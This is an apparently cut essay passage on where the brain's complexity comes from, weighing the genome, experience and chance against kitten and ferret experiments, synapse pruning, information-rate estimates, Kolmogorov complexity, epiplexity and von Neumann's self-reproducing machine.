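In experiments reported in 1963, Torsten Wiesel and David Hubel sewed shut one eye of each kitten and reopened it two or three months later. The eye was healthy, but the kittens behaved as though they were blind in it. In a normal cat, about four-fifths of the cells in the primary visual cortex respond to both eyes. In these kittens, only one of 84 cells responded to the eye that had been sewn shut.

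Closing an adult cat's eye for just as long had no such effect. Hubel and Wiesel later found that kittens are vulnerable from about their fourth week until the end of their third month, and that closing an eye for only a few days can cause damage when they are most vulnerable. Closing both eyes did less damage than they expected, which suggests that the eyes compete for cells. They also found that kittens with no visual experience already had cells that responded to both eyes and to lines at particular angles. So this circuit was at least partly in place before visual experience, but it needed normal experience to keep working.

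Closing one eye changed an enormous number of cells but supplied hardly any information. The left eye, the right eye or neither could be closed, and picking one of three possibilities takes 1.6 bits. Listing the connections that changed would take many more bits.

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, make a similar calculation for kittens that grew up surrounded by vertical stripes. Because a kitten can tilt its head, they assume it saw lines within 20 degrees of vertical, which covers 40 of the 180 degrees of possible angles. They conclude that a brain that learned this perfectly gained log₂(180 ÷ 40), or about 2 bits. But that figure measures only how much the stripes narrow down the angle of a single line. Specifying the range of angles, with its centre and width each to the nearest ten degrees, would take about eight bits, which is still tiny.

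A visual system does not have to learn the mixture of angles, colours and fine detail separately for each part of a scene, because the mixture is much the same in the top left as in the bottom right. The human retina has millions of neurons of only about 100 types, and a change to one type can alter circuits across the whole retina.

### Ferrets that saw with their auditory cortex

Experience can adjust a visual circuit. Mriganka Sur's laboratory tested whether different input could also change a brain region's function. The team operated on newborn ferrets so that axons from the retina grew into the part of the thalamus that normally relays signals from the ears. The auditory cortex on that side of the brain then received signals from the eyes. Its cells came to respond to lines at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do, and formed a rough map of what the animal could see.

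In 2000, Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Sur reported that such ferrets responded to these signals as if they were seeing something, not hearing it. The researchers first trained the ferrets to go to one spout for a reward after a light and to another after a sound, using only lights that the normal side of the brain would process. When they then showed lights that the rewired side would process, the ferrets went to the spout for lights. The ferrets could also tell fine stripes from coarse ones using the rewired side, though less well than a normal ferret can.

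The genome does not need separate, complete designs for the visual and auditory cortex. A more general circuit can take on much of its function from its input, so the genome has to encode much less information.

But the rewired ferrets do not show how much *experience* contributes. A ferret's eyes open about a month after birth, and retinal waves reach its brain before then, so some of the reorganisation may have come from activity that carried no information about the outside world. The auditory cortex also kept some of its own organisation, and its map of angles was less orderly than the one in a normal visual cortex.

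### Growing a surplus and keeping part of it

The French neuroscientist Jean-Pierre Changeux has argued since the 1970s that experience shapes the brain largely by removing connections, and he later wrote that "to learn is to eliminate." According to the theory he published in 1973 with Philippe Courrège and Antoine Danchin, growing neurons first make far more synapses than the adult will need, and chance affects where they form. These synapses are unstable. Activity makes some permanent, and the others disappear.

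The theory resembles natural selection. It reduces what the genome has to specify, because the genome must limit which connections can form but not determine which ones last. It also allows two brains to end up with different wiring and behave in the same way.

Muscles provide some of the clearest evidence. In a newborn rat, axons from several neurons connect to each muscle fibre, and within a few weeks all but one withdraw. Changeux and a colleague found that making the muscle less active delayed this withdrawal. In the human cortex, synapses become densest within the first three years and then thin out until about puberty. In the frontal areas that help with planning, the thinning continues into the twenties.

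*Multilevel development of cognitive abilities in an artificial neural network* describes a simulated network that learns in this way. It learns to recognise handwritten digits as some of its synapses strengthen and others fade away.

Selecting which synapses to keep could record a great deal of information. Choosing which half of a set to keep takes almost one bit per synapse in the set. If a brain started with 200 trillion synapses and kept 100 trillion, the choice could record up to 25 terabytes, though some of that would be noise if chance decided between equally good synapses.

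In 1996, Dale Purves and colleagues argued that developing nervous systems mostly build connections rather than eliminate them. In one cluster of nerve cells in the rat, for example, the number of axons that connect to each cell falls from about five to one after birth, but the total number of synapses rises because the remaining axon makes many more. Learning also produces new synapses in older animals. In 2009, researchers saw new spines grow in the brains of mice within an hour after the mice began learning to reach for food.

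A fall in the number of synapses is also weak evidence that experience determined which ones survived. In the 1980s, Jean-Pierre Bourgeois, Pasko Rakic and a colleague delivered monkeys about three weeks early, which gave them three extra weeks of vision. The density of synapses in their visual cortex still depended on the time since conception rather than the time since birth. So the rise and fall in synapse numbers may follow an internal timetable, even if experience affects which synapses survive.

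*A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain*, which defends Changeux's theory, puts the number of adult synapses at about 10¹⁵ and says that half of them form after birth, at about a million a second. With the lower count of 100 trillion, the rate would be about 100,000 a second. Here too, a synapse that forms after birth does not necessarily record anything about the world. I think Changeux is probably right that activity selects synapses, but wrong to emphasize elimination so much, since the brain seems to add and remove synapses throughout life.

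### What reaches the eye and what reaches behaviour

Another approach is to measure the information that comes in. Zheng and Meister estimate that one of the eye's cones, the cells that detect colour and fine detail, can transmit about 270 bits a second, so six million cones can transmit 1.6 billion. But the optic nerve has only about a million axons. At 50 signals a second and two bits a signal, these can carry at most 100 million bits a second.

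Behaviour uses far less information. A skilled typist types 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about ten bits a second. In a memory contest, a champion studied a shuffled pack of cards for 12.74 seconds and recalled the order five minutes later. There are about 2²²⁶ possible orders, so the champion took in about 18 bits a second. Zheng and Meister find similar rates in many activities, although reading and recognising objects can reach 30 to 50 bits a second.

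The low figure depends on what counts as information. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the figure measures how quickly a person determines the outcome of a task. In typing, the choice of key counts because it changes the text, but pressing the same key a little harder does not count. Neurons may still have to control that pressure, and a person may get better at controlling it with practice.

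Some scientists accept the figure only for conscious tasks. Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025) reports that Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist there, called the findings for conscious tasks "airtight" but thought that including unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates. Zheng and Meister reply that nobody has made a convincing case for a large hidden flow of information into the brain, and they use the striped kittens to show how little information such learning may take in. Their reply works well against the idea that millions of images must leave millions of separate traces, but it is less convincing for skills like walking, which involve much more than the average angle of a line.

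### What people keep

People forget much of what they take in, so Landauer (1986), in *How Much Do People Remember?*, tried to estimate how much stays in long-term memory. Merkle (1988) describes the method in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* In the experiments Landauer used, people read text, looked at pictures or heard music and nonsense syllables, then answered questions minutes or days later. The questions were often multiple choice, so that even a vague memory would help. He compared the scores with those of people who had never seen the material, converted the difference into bits and divided by the time spent studying.

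The estimated rate of learning was about two bits a second whatever the material, which adds up to somewhat more than 10⁹ bits in a lifetime. 10⁹ bits is 125 megabytes, about twice the capacity of the 8.2% of the genome that seems to matter. The estimate leaves out physical skills, such as riding a bicycle, and any memories that a test can't detect, so people may store more than this.

Language provides a check on a single kind of knowledge. Mollica and Piantadosi (2019), in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, estimate how much a child has to learn by comparing the possibilities before and after learning:

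| What an English speaker has learned | Best guess in bits |
|---|---|
| The sounds of the language | 750 |
| The sounds of each word | 400,000 |
| What each word means | 12,000,000 |
| How common each word is | 80,000 |
| Grammar | about 700 |

The total is about 12.5 million bits, but the plausible range runs from 0.8 million to 41 million. Nearly all of the total depends on Mollica and Piantadosi's assumption that a word's meaning is a position in a space of 300 dimensions, with one bit for each dimension. They multiply those 300 bits by 40,000 words and idioms. They get the small figure for grammar by counting the ways to group the words in each of 111 textbook sentences. In "Bill met John", for example, a listener has to know that "met" goes with "John", which takes one bit.

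One best-guess estimate is that a child learns about 1,900 bits of language a day for 18 years. At ten bits a second, this would take just over three minutes a day. A child could therefore learn a language at a low rate, even if the real process is much less efficient.

### Twenty years of waking life

Suppose that someone is awake for 16 hours a day for 20 years. That is

20 × 365 × 16 × 3,600 ≈ 4.2 × 10⁸ seconds.

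How much information arrives in this time depends on where we measure it. *The restless brain* gives much lower rates for the optic nerve and the visual cortex than Zheng and Meister's figures imply, so the table includes both.

| Place of measurement | Bits a second | Total in 20 years | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cones of one eye | 10⁹ | 4.2 × 10¹⁷ bits | about 120 times the wiring list |
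| Optic nerve (Zheng and Meister) | at most 10⁸ | 4.2 × 10¹⁶ bits | 12 times the wiring list |
| Optic nerve (*The restless brain*) | 10⁶ | 4.2 × 10¹⁴ bits | about an eighth of the wiring list |
| First stage of the visual cortex (*The restless brain*) | 10⁴ | 4.2 × 10¹² bits | nearly 700 times the genome |
| Behaviour | 10 | 4.2 × 10⁹ bits | two-thirds of the genome |
| Long-term memory (Landauer) | 2 | 8.4 × 10⁸ bits | about a seventh of the genome |

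The rate for the visual cortex is probably too low. Zheng and Meister calculate that even a cortical neuron that fires fairly rarely transmits about ten bits a second, so a thousand neurons could carry all 10⁴ bits a second.

The total from the cones is 100 million times the total from behaviour because the two measure different things. If you watch rain through a window, your cones respond to the movement of every drop, and each response counts towards the higher figure. If someone later asks about the weather, you need only remember that it rained. The higher figure also includes a lot of repetition, since neighbouring cones receive similar light and a scene changes little from one moment to the next.

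Neither figure measures how much experience changes the brain. The rate at the cones is an upper limit on the information that could come in through one eye, but most of that information leaves no lasting trace. The rate in behaviour could be too high, because people forget most of what they use, or too low, because they also learn some things that no typing test or memory contest would reveal.

Posfai uses the higher kind of figure when he attributes the brain's complexity to sensory input. He estimates that more data enters the brain in four minutes than the chromosomes contain. But he points out that everyone's input is different, while almost everyone develops the same basic abilities. Circuits for seeing must therefore depend mainly on what people's experiences have in common, such as edges and moving objects, and these common features may take very little information to describe.

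### What this concedes to the complexity claim

Defenders of the complexity claim are right that the brain received some of its information rather than generating it all. A person who knows 40,000 words learned them from other people, directly or through books, and no rule of growth could have produced them. A fair comparison therefore sets the adult brain against the genome plus everything the person has learned. By Landauer's estimate, adding what the person has learned raises the known supply of information from about 775 megabytes to about 900.

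Experience adds too little information to close the gap with the wiring list, which would take 450 terabytes to store. Zheng and Meister calculate that even a century of learning at ten bits a second, without sleep, would add less than four gigabytes. To fill the list from experience, people would have to retain information at closer to the rate it enters the eye, and nobody has found evidence that they do.

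Experience is even less able to explain the gap between genome and brain in a newborn baby, who has heard some muffled voices but has had almost nothing to look at. If about half of an adult's 100 trillion synapses form before birth, a list of the baby's connections would take about 225 terabytes, nearly 300,000 times the capacity of the genome.

Someone defending the DNA counterexample might object that the concession is too generous, because innate structure determines what an animal can learn. A 1966 experiment by John Garcia and Robert Koelling is good evidence for this. They gave rats flavoured water while a light flashed and a clicker sounded. Rats that then became ill avoided the flavour, while rats that received an electric shock avoided the light and noise. Both groups had experienced the flavour together with the light and noise, but they were predisposed to connect illness with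 taste and pain with sights and sounds.

Innate structure can also greatly reduce how much a child has to learn. For their lowest estimate, Mollica and Piantadosi suppose that a child is born with all 40,000 concepts and only has to match them to words. This takes log₂(40,000!) bits, or about 14 bits a word, instead of 300. A child is very unlikely to be born with the concept of a carburettor, but may well be born with some simpler concepts, or with a tendency to notice objects and people.

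Limits on what a person can learn do not determine what they will learn. A baby born to French parents but raised in an English-speaking family learns English. The genome makes it possible to learn either language, and experience supplies the information that determines which one the child learns. Innate structure reduces the number of bits that experience must supply, but cannot reduce it to zero.

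Learners can also end up with more than they received. From the late 1970s, schools in Nicaragua brought together deaf children who had no shared sign language, and the children developed one themselves. In 2004, Ann Senghas and colleagues compared how people described something rolling down a hill. Hearing Nicaraguans usually showed the rolling and the descent in a single gesture. Younger signers, who had learned from older children, often used two signs in a row, one for rolling and one for descending. Signers can combine these separate signs with others to describe new events. The older children had used this method much less, so the younger ones seem to have developed much of it themselves.

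## Do the theorems of information theory support the argument?

The younger signers in Nicaragua seem to have ended up with more language than anyone had taught them. Two theorems of information theory, the mathematics of measuring and transmitting information, appear to rule this out. The theorems are correct, but they rule out much less than the complexity claim does. Roughly, both mean that processing something cannot increase the information in it, which looks like a proof of the claim if "complex" means containing a lot of information.

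### Two measures of information

In 1948, the engineer Claude Shannon defined the *entropy* of a source of messages as

*H*(*X*) = Σ *p*(*x*) log₂(1 ÷ *p*(*x*)),

where *p*(*x*) is the probability of message *x* and the sum runs over every possible message. Entropy is the average number of bits per message that an ideal code would need. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit per toss. A coin that lands heads 99 times in 100 has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, because we can nearly always guess the result.

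Entropy describes a source of messages, not any single message. Grünwald and Vitányi point out in *Algorithmic information theory* (2008) that a source with only two possible messages has an entropy of at most one bit, however intricate the messages are. Entropy is therefore an awkward way to measure the complexity of one particular brain.

Andrei Kolmogorov proposed a measure of the complexity of individual objects in the 1960s. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of *x*, written *K*(*x*), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints *x* and then stops. To apply it to a brain, we first have to describe the brain as a string of bits, such as the wiring list. Switching from one programming language to another changes *K*(*x*) by at most a fixed number of bits, whatever *x* is, because a program can begin with a translator between the two languages. For a source with a simple description,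 the average Kolmogorov complexity of its messages is close to its entropy.

Most long strings have no short program that prints them, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. If we toss a fair coin a million times and record the results, the chance that some program at least 20 bits shorter than the record can print it is less than one in a million.

We can show that a string is simple by finding a short program for it, but showing that it is complex is much harder. In 1974, Gregory Chaitin proved that every consistent system of axioms has a limit, and that the system cannot prove any particular string's complexity is above it. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) puts this limit at no more than a few thousand bits in typical cases, while the genome can hold 6.2 billion bits. So even someone with a complete map of a human brain could not expect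 to prove mathematically that its wiring needs a longer description than the genome.

### What a process can add to its starting material

The theorem that most resembles the complexity claim concerns a process *f* that turns a starting object *x* into a result *f*(*x*), without any random events along the way:

*K*(*f*(*x*)) ≤ *K*(*x*) + *K*(*f*) + *c*.

We can prove this by combining the shortest program that prints *x*, the shortest program that carries out *f*, and a short instruction that runs the first program and passes its output to the second. The combined program prints *f*(*x*), and its length is *K*(*x*) + *K*(*f*) + *c*, where *c* is the length of the added instruction. The shortest program for *f*(*x*) can't be longer than this one.

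According to the theorem, the shortest description of a result can be no longer than those of the process and its starting material combined, apart from the small constant. The result can still be more complex than either of them. Suppose a machine contains a record of a million coin tosses and we give it a record of another million. If it prints both, the output takes about two million bits to describe, about twice as many as the machine or the record we gave it. A defender of the complexity claim can reply that the maker is the machine and the record we gave it together, but then "maker" has to include everything that affected the result.

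The number of steps also counts as part of the process. If a machine repeats a simple rule *t* times, we may need to specify *t* to get the right result, which takes about log₂ *t* bits. Specifying the number of nanoseconds in nine months of growth, for example, would take only about 55 bits.

Entropy obeys a similar rule. A process without random events can't increase it, so *H*(*f*(*X*)) ≤ *H*(*X*).

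### Information about something else

The *data processing inequality* is a theorem about how much one thing reveals about another. The *mutual information* between two things, written *I*(*W*; *X*), is the average number of bits that knowing one of them saves us when we describe the other. If *W* affects *X*, and *Y* depends on *W* only through *X*, then

*I*(*W*; *Y*) ≤ *I*(*W*; *X*).

For example, let *W* be a car's number plate, *X* a blurred photograph of it and *Y* the same photograph after a computer has sharpened it. If the blur leaves four equally likely plates, software that has only the photograph has at most a one-in-four chance of picking the right one. The sharpened photograph may show a crisp plate, but it contains no more information about the real plate than the blurred one does.

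The inequality, which people cite as a limit on complexity, only limits how much *Y* can reveal about something else. It does not limit the total amount of information in *Y*. For example, the software could add a million random specks to the picture, which would greatly increase its entropy without revealing anything more about the plate.

The inequality also does not apply if there is another route from *W* to *Y*. Software that can consult a register of local cars may work out which of the four plates is real. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) makes this point about AI models that learn from data generated by other models. The inequality holds only if the process is closed, and anything that brings in outside evidence, such as a program that checks answers, opens it. Randomness inside the process does not open it, because that randomness has no connection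 with the source.

Leonid Levin proved that a deterministic computation can increase the information one string contains about another by at most a constant, as *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* explains. A computation that also uses coin tosses can gain more by chance, but according to *Algorithmic Statistics*, the probability of gaining *d* bits this way is at most about 2⁻ᵈ, or about one in a million for 20 bits.

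This means that a claim similar to the complexity claim is true. A rat that has never met a fox fears the smell of one, so the rat's brain contains some information about foxes. Growth alone could not have produced that information, except by a very lucky accident. It must already have been in the genome, the egg or something else that had been in contact with a world containing foxes. Natural selection is a form of contact with the world, so this reasoning does not count against evolution, although some critics of evolution have built "conservation of information" arguments on similar theorems.

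### Where the brain's bits could come from

We can apply the Kolmogorov inequality to a brain if we treat its growth as a computation. The inputs are the genome, the egg with its contents, the laws of physics, the surroundings (including everything the person learns) and the outcomes of chance events. Then

*K*(brain) ≤ *K*(genome) + *K*(egg) + *K*(laws) + *K*(surroundings) + *K*(chance) + *c*.

Subtracting *K*(genome) from both sides shows that anything in the brain's shortest description that the genome can't account for must come from the other inputs. This assumes that a computer could in principle simulate the physics of growth to any precision. Quantum events that nothing determines would count as chance.

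The calculation is most informative for a newborn, who has learned very little. Its wiring list would take about 225 terabytes. The genome can supply at most 775 megabytes, and the known equations of physics and their measured constants would fit in a short document. Nobody has measured how much the egg contributes, but Dancoff and Quastler's highest guess for a cell was 10¹² bits, or 125 gigabytes. Even if the egg contributes that much, these inputs total less than a thousandth of the list. The womb adds something, but it is hard to see how it could supply hundreds of terabytes of instructions. So either the list has a far shorter description, or chance determined most of it.

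Both are probably true to some extent. Growth rules like those in the fly's eye may shorten the description of a human brain. But chance could easily supply a huge number of bits. If chance determined which of a thousand suitable neighbours each synapse in an adult brain connects to, that alone would add ten bits per synapse, or 125 terabytes in total. The genome never contained those bits, so no program could recover them from it.

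So a version of the complexity claim holds. A description of everything that goes into a brain, taken together, must be at least about as long as a description of the brain itself. But this gives very little support to the argument about intelligent makers. Most of that length may come from accidents, such as which molecule happened to reach a receptor first, and these are neither a maker nor intelligent.

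### A long list from a short program

A list with no visible pattern can have a short description. The "random" numbers that computers produce are an example. Finzi and colleagues cite JAX, a programming library that generates them by encrypting the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, with a secret number called a *seed* as the key.

We could wire an imaginary brain in the same way, by numbering its 100 trillion synapses, encrypting each number and using the result to choose one of 86 billion neurons as the target. The full list of targets would take 450 terabytes. It should pass the usual statistical tests for randomness, and ordinary compression programs could barely shrink it. But a program of a few kilobytes could generate the whole list, so the list's Kolmogorov complexity is tiny.

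This imaginary brain would presumably be useless. It shows only that failing to compress a list is weak evidence that the list has no short description. If biologists one day map every synapse in a human brain and can't compress the map, the growth rules could still be short.

### Coin tosses and a program that prints everything

In the encryption example, the results only look random. The mathematician John von Neumann pointed out that arithmetic can't produce truly random digits. Real chance events, however, add new bits every time. A program that tosses a physical coin a million times needs very few instructions, but its output almost certainly has a Kolmogorov complexity of about a million bits, and that complexity grows without limit as the program keeps running.

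A process with access to chance can therefore produce something with a much longer description than its own. If "complex" means having a long description, this refutes the complexity claim. The refutation is not very satisfying, because most people who call a brain complex don't mean that it is random like a record of coin tosses.

A simple process can also produce complex objects without randomness. A very short program can print every string of one bit, then every string of two bits, and so on forever. Given enough time, it will print every genome and every brain's wiring list. Nearly all the strings it prints are more complex than the program. So a part of the output can need a longer description than the whole output.

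A program that prints every string of a million bits doesn't violate the inequality. We can pick out one string only by saying where it is in the output, and for a typical string that takes about a million bits. The program produces the string only as part of the full list, and the person who picks it out supplies the information that the program lacked.

A similar argument applies only weakly to evolution. A human being is one of millions of species that evolution has produced, but picking one species out of eight million takes just 23 bits. If a person needs a much longer description than the process of evolution, that must be mainly because of chance events and the environments that shaped our ancestors.

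### Bennett's logical depth

Kolmogorov complexity ignores how long a program takes to run. In 1988, the physicist Charles Bennett proposed *logical depth*, which measures that time. An object's depth is the running time of the fastest program that produces it, counting only programs that are the shortest possible or slightly longer. Bennett included the slightly longer programs because a few extra bits can sometimes save an enormous amount of time.

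A string of a million zeros is shallow, because a short program prints it almost at once. A record of a million coin tosses is also shallow, because its shortest program contains the record and prints it. The digits of pi are deeper, and the result of a long calculation with no shortcut would be deeper still. Depth is low for both repetition and noise, so it is closer than Kolmogorov complexity to what people have in mind when they marvel at an eye or a brain.

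If "complex" means deep, the complexity claim is again false. A simple process can turn a shallow object into a deep one if it runs for long enough. But Bennett also proved that this is very unlikely to happen quickly, a result he called the slow-growth law. The law explains part of the claim's appeal, because somebody who finds a watch on a heath is right to infer that it has a long history, though the law gives no reason to think that this history included an intelligent being.

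Nobody can calculate the depth of a brain. If a brain is deep, some of its depth may come from the nine months it took to grow and some from the much longer history that produced the genome.

### Structure that a limited observer can learn

The encrypted wiring list creates a problem for all these measures. Its Kolmogorov complexity is low because a short program prints it, but anyone who lacks the seed will find it as unpredictable as coin tosses. Finzi and colleagues argue that a useful measure should depend on how much computing the observer can do. They also want to separate noise from patterns that an observer could learn.

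Their measure is called *epiplexity*, short for "epistemic complexity". Imagine compressing a set of data into a file with two parts. One part is a program that assigns a probability to every possible set of data. The other contains the extra bits needed to recover the actual data, and it gets shorter as the program's predictions improve. Finzi and colleagues allow only programs that run within a time limit *T*, and choose the program *P* that makes

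|*P*| + *E*[log₂(1 ÷ *P*(*X*))]

as small as possible. Here |*P*| is the length of the program in bits, and the other term is the average length of the remaining part of the file. The length of the best program is the epiplexity, or *structural information*. The remaining part is the *time-bounded entropy*, which measures what still looks random to an observer with that much computing time.

For coin tosses, the best program treats heads and tails as equally likely. This program is very short, so the epiplexity is tiny and nearly all of the file is noise. For a string that alternates between 0 and 1, the epiplexity and the noise are both tiny. Epiplexity is high only when describing the patterns takes a long program and that program improves the predictions enough to justify its length.

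Nobody can search through all possible programs, so Finzi and colleagues trained neural networks and estimated how much each one learned. For a rough estimate, they plotted the network's prediction error during training and measured the area between the curve and its final level. This area is small if the error stays high or falls at once to its final level, and large if the error keeps falling for a long time. They also used a more rigorous method, which usually gives a figure several times smaller but tends to rank data in the same order.

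They tested the idea on *cellular automata*, programs like Rule 110, using three other rules that are also eight bits long. They started with random rows of 64 squares, applied a rule 48 times and trained language models to predict the final row from the first.

| Rule | How training went | Noise | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | The model soon predicted the result almost perfectly | Low | Low |
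| 30 | The model made no progress | Very high | Low |
| 54 | The model kept improving slowly | Medium | High |

Rule 15 produces a repeating pattern that is easy to learn, and Rule 30 produces something close to noise. Rule 54 produces small patterns that move along the row and collide in regular ways, and a model that learns their behaviour can predict part of the result. The length of a rule therefore doesn't predict how much there is to learn from its output.

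The order of the data can matter too. In another test, some models were trained on chess games with the moves followed by the final position, while others were given the final position first and had to predict the moves that led to it. Kolmogorov complexity is the same for both orders, apart from a small constant, but putting the position first made the task harder and the epiplexity higher. The models trained that way later did better at judging which player was ahead and by how much, and equally well at chess puzzles. This suggests that epiplexity measures something useful, although Finzi and colleagues stress that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee success at any particular task.

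### Learning strategies that the process never used

Finzi and colleagues also report that a model can learn strategies that played no part in producing its data. They quote an example from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. A reader who predicts the murderer's name in a murder mystery must have worked it out from the clues, whereas the writer could choose the murderer first and then invent the clues.

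One of their experiments applied Rule 30 four times to rows of 32 squares. The model had to predict the final row from the original row with some squares hidden. Generating the data took two easy steps, running the rule and hiding the squares. To predict well, the model had to account for the possible values of the hidden squares. Its final error matched the best possible result, but the computing needed to reach it grew exponentially with the number of hidden squares, as we would expect if the model tried every possibility and rejected those that didn't fit. The estimated epiplexity also rose as more squares were hidden.

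The clearer experiment used sequences built from eight symbols. A table gave the probability that each symbol would follow each of the others, and a program used the table to generate a sequence of 512 symbols. The model was given the table's entries for only some of the symbols. It could look up those probabilities, but it had to estimate the missing ones from how often symbols had followed each other so far. Its final error showed that it learned to do both, although the program that generated the sequences never estimated anything. Epiplexity was higher when the model had part of the table than when it had all or none of it.

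These results count against the idea that a learner can only recover what went into making its data. They don't contradict the Kolmogorov inequality. A trained model is computed from the data, the training program and some random numbers, so its shortest description can't be much longer than the descriptions of those inputs combined. The model has gained a useful strategy, which took a lot of computing to find.

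Another experiment makes it doubtful that the extra structure is in the data at all. Finzi and colleagues returned to Rule 54 and let some models work through the intermediate rows one at a time. With little computing time, this didn't help, and the best models learned more and more about the moving patterns. But above a certain amount of computing, the step-by-step models suddenly did better, and the estimated epiplexity dropped sharply. These models had probably learned to run the rule itself, which takes a much shorter program.

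So the moving patterns are shortcuts for an observer who lacks the computing time to run the rule, and an observer with more time may not need them. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the measure to markets, makes the related point that the remaining epiplexity can collapse if a learner receives the program that generated the data. Finzi and colleagues think the drop they saw with Rule 54 is unusual, because nobody has enough computing power to predict most natural data by simulating the physics behind it. That seems right for brains too, but it means that the claim "this process produced more structure than it contained" is about an observer as well as a process.

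### What Finzi and colleagues have proved

The strongest theorem in the paper concerns noise. A good random number generator can turn a short seed into a very long string that no fast program can distinguish from coin tosses. Finzi and colleagues prove that such a string has almost the greatest possible time-bounded entropy, but almost no epiplexity. A deterministic process can therefore create an enormous amount of apparent randomness. The theorem assumes that such generators exist, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved.

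The theorem about structure is much weaker. Under a similar assumption, Finzi and colleagues prove that there are sets of data whose epiplexity grows at least as fast as the logarithm of their length. For a trillion bits of data, the logarithm is only about 40. The proof gives no example of such data.

The results for Rule 54 and the hidden table are measurements of the networks that the researchers trained. They don't rule out a shorter program that predicts the same data equally well in the same time.

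The statement that would count most against the complexity claim is still a conjecture. Finzi and colleagues suspect that there is no general limit on how far the epiplexity of a program's output can exceed the program's length, even for an observer with more computing time than the program used. If they are right, a short program could produce data that take an arbitrarily long program to understand efficiently. They also expect this kind of complexity to appear in Conway's Game of Life, a cellular automaton on a two-dimensional grid, but haven't proved that either.

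Their view seems to conflict with *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, which argues that generated data can help a model only if information enters from outside. I think the conflict is mostly about what the model is supposed to learn. The rules of chess determine which moves are good, so a program such as AlphaZero can learn to play well from the rules alone, given enough computing. But it could never work out from those rules who won last year's world championship. A process that gets no information from outside can make the consequences of what it already has easier to use, but it can't discover facts about the world that don't follow from what it has.

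Other researchers have begun to use epiplexity as a goal. *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) trains one model to generate data for another, the learner. The generator is rewarded when a new batch of its data reduces the learner's errors on stored earlier examples. A generator that produced only noise or repetition should get very little reward, because neither would help the learner keep improving.

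### Von Neumann's machine that builds itself

Von Neumann tested the complexity claim by asking whether one could design a machine that builds another as complicated as itself, rather than by measuring information. In a 1948 lecture, *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, he described the intuition that this must be impossible. If machine A can build machine B, A would seem to need a complete description of B, plus the equipment to read it and carry it out, so A should be more complicated than B. But he noted that living things contradict this whenever they reproduce, and that they have become more complicated over long periods of evolution.

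His machine floats in a reservoir of loose parts, of about a dozen kinds. It has three components:

- A constructor, which builds any machine from a coded instruction that describes it.
- A copier, which duplicates any instruction without having to understand it.
- A controller, which makes the constructor build a new machine, makes the copier duplicate the instruction, puts the copy into the new machine and releases it.

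If the machine has an instruction that describes these three components, it builds another constructor, copier and controller and gives them a copy of the instruction. The result is identical to the original, so the machine has reproduced.

The design avoids the regress that troubled preformation. Von Neumann's instruction describes only the three components, and the machine passes the instruction on by copying it. The instruction therefore doesn't need to contain a description of itself, as a complete description of the machine would. Cells also use DNA both as instructions and as something to copy. Von Neumann gave his lecture five years before Watson and Crick published the structure of DNA.

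The machine can also build something with more parts than itself. If its instruction includes a description of a device that the machine lacks, such as a pump, the offspring will have a pump as well as everything the parent has. If "complex" means having many parts, the offspring is more complex. But its Kolmogorov complexity is about the same, because the parent's instruction already described the pump. Von Neumann himself wrote that a larger and more complex product would presumably need a still larger instruction.

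His design therefore doesn't explain where longer instructions come from, but he did show how changes to them could be inherited. A random change to the description of the constructor, copier or controller will usually make the offspring sterile. If the change is to the description of the pump, the offspring can still reproduce, and all its descendants will have the altered pump.

Von Neumann knew that real genes probably work differently, and thought that a gene contains only "general pointers, general cues" instead of a complete description of what it helps to build. In the same lecture, he suggested that the wiring of the visual brain might itself be the simplest description of what the brain counts as a visual resemblance. These two ideas are hard to combine. If a few cues in the genome are enough to grow the wiring, then the wiring has a shorter description. His suggestion about vision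 could be right only if experience or chance supplies most of the wiring's detail.

### Is there a threshold?

Von Neumann also proposed a minimum level of complication. He thought machines below it can build only simpler machines, while those above it can build machines as complicated as themselves or more so. On this view, the complexity claim is a reasonable generalisation from factory tools, which are below that level, but is wrong about living things, which are above it.

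Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, note that von Neumann had no clear definition of the complexity threshold and described complication loosely as "the potentiality to do things". In lectures in 1949, he guessed that the minimum number of parts was in the millions, but admitted that he had no good estimate. Zhang and colleagues suggest measuring the threshold by the length of the shortest description of a machine that can reproduce. That would tell us how complex a machine has to be to copy itself, but it would not show that machines above that level produce more complex ones.

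*The Von Neumann Threshold of Self-Reproducing Systems* gives a more formal version. It defines a "generation rank", which measures a thing's ability to produce descendants that can themselves reproduce. It proves that this rank falls from parent to offspring in most cases, but that there is a threshold, as von Neumann supposed. But the theorem is about the ability to reproduce, which is not a measure of complexity, since a bacterium can reproduce as well as a whale can.

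Von Neumann did more to show that a machine can copy itself than to show that it can build something more complex. He worked out much of a detailed design for a self-copying machine on an endless grid of squares, each in one of 29 states. He died in 1957 before finishing it, and his colleague Arthur Burks later showed how to complete it. According to *Self-Reproduction and Evolution in Cellular Automata* (2024), von Neumann solved the problem of self-reproduction explicitly but answered the question about growing complexity only in principle. He never described in detail a system in which complexity grows.

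*Evolution in Virtual Worlds* (2017) points out that von Neumann showed his machines could become more complex, but he didn't explain what would drive them to do so. For example, he didn't consider how competition or other interactions between machines might favour the more complicated ones.

Later experiments showed how much this matters. In 1984, Christopher Langton designed a loop of only 86 squares that copies itself on a grid. That is far fewer than the millions of parts von Neumann guessed, partly because the loop can build only more loops. In 1999, Hiroki Sayama modified the loops so that they could change as they collided and competed for space. They evolved, but mostly towards smaller loops, which could copy themselves faster.

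## Is the genome really the source of the brain's complexity?

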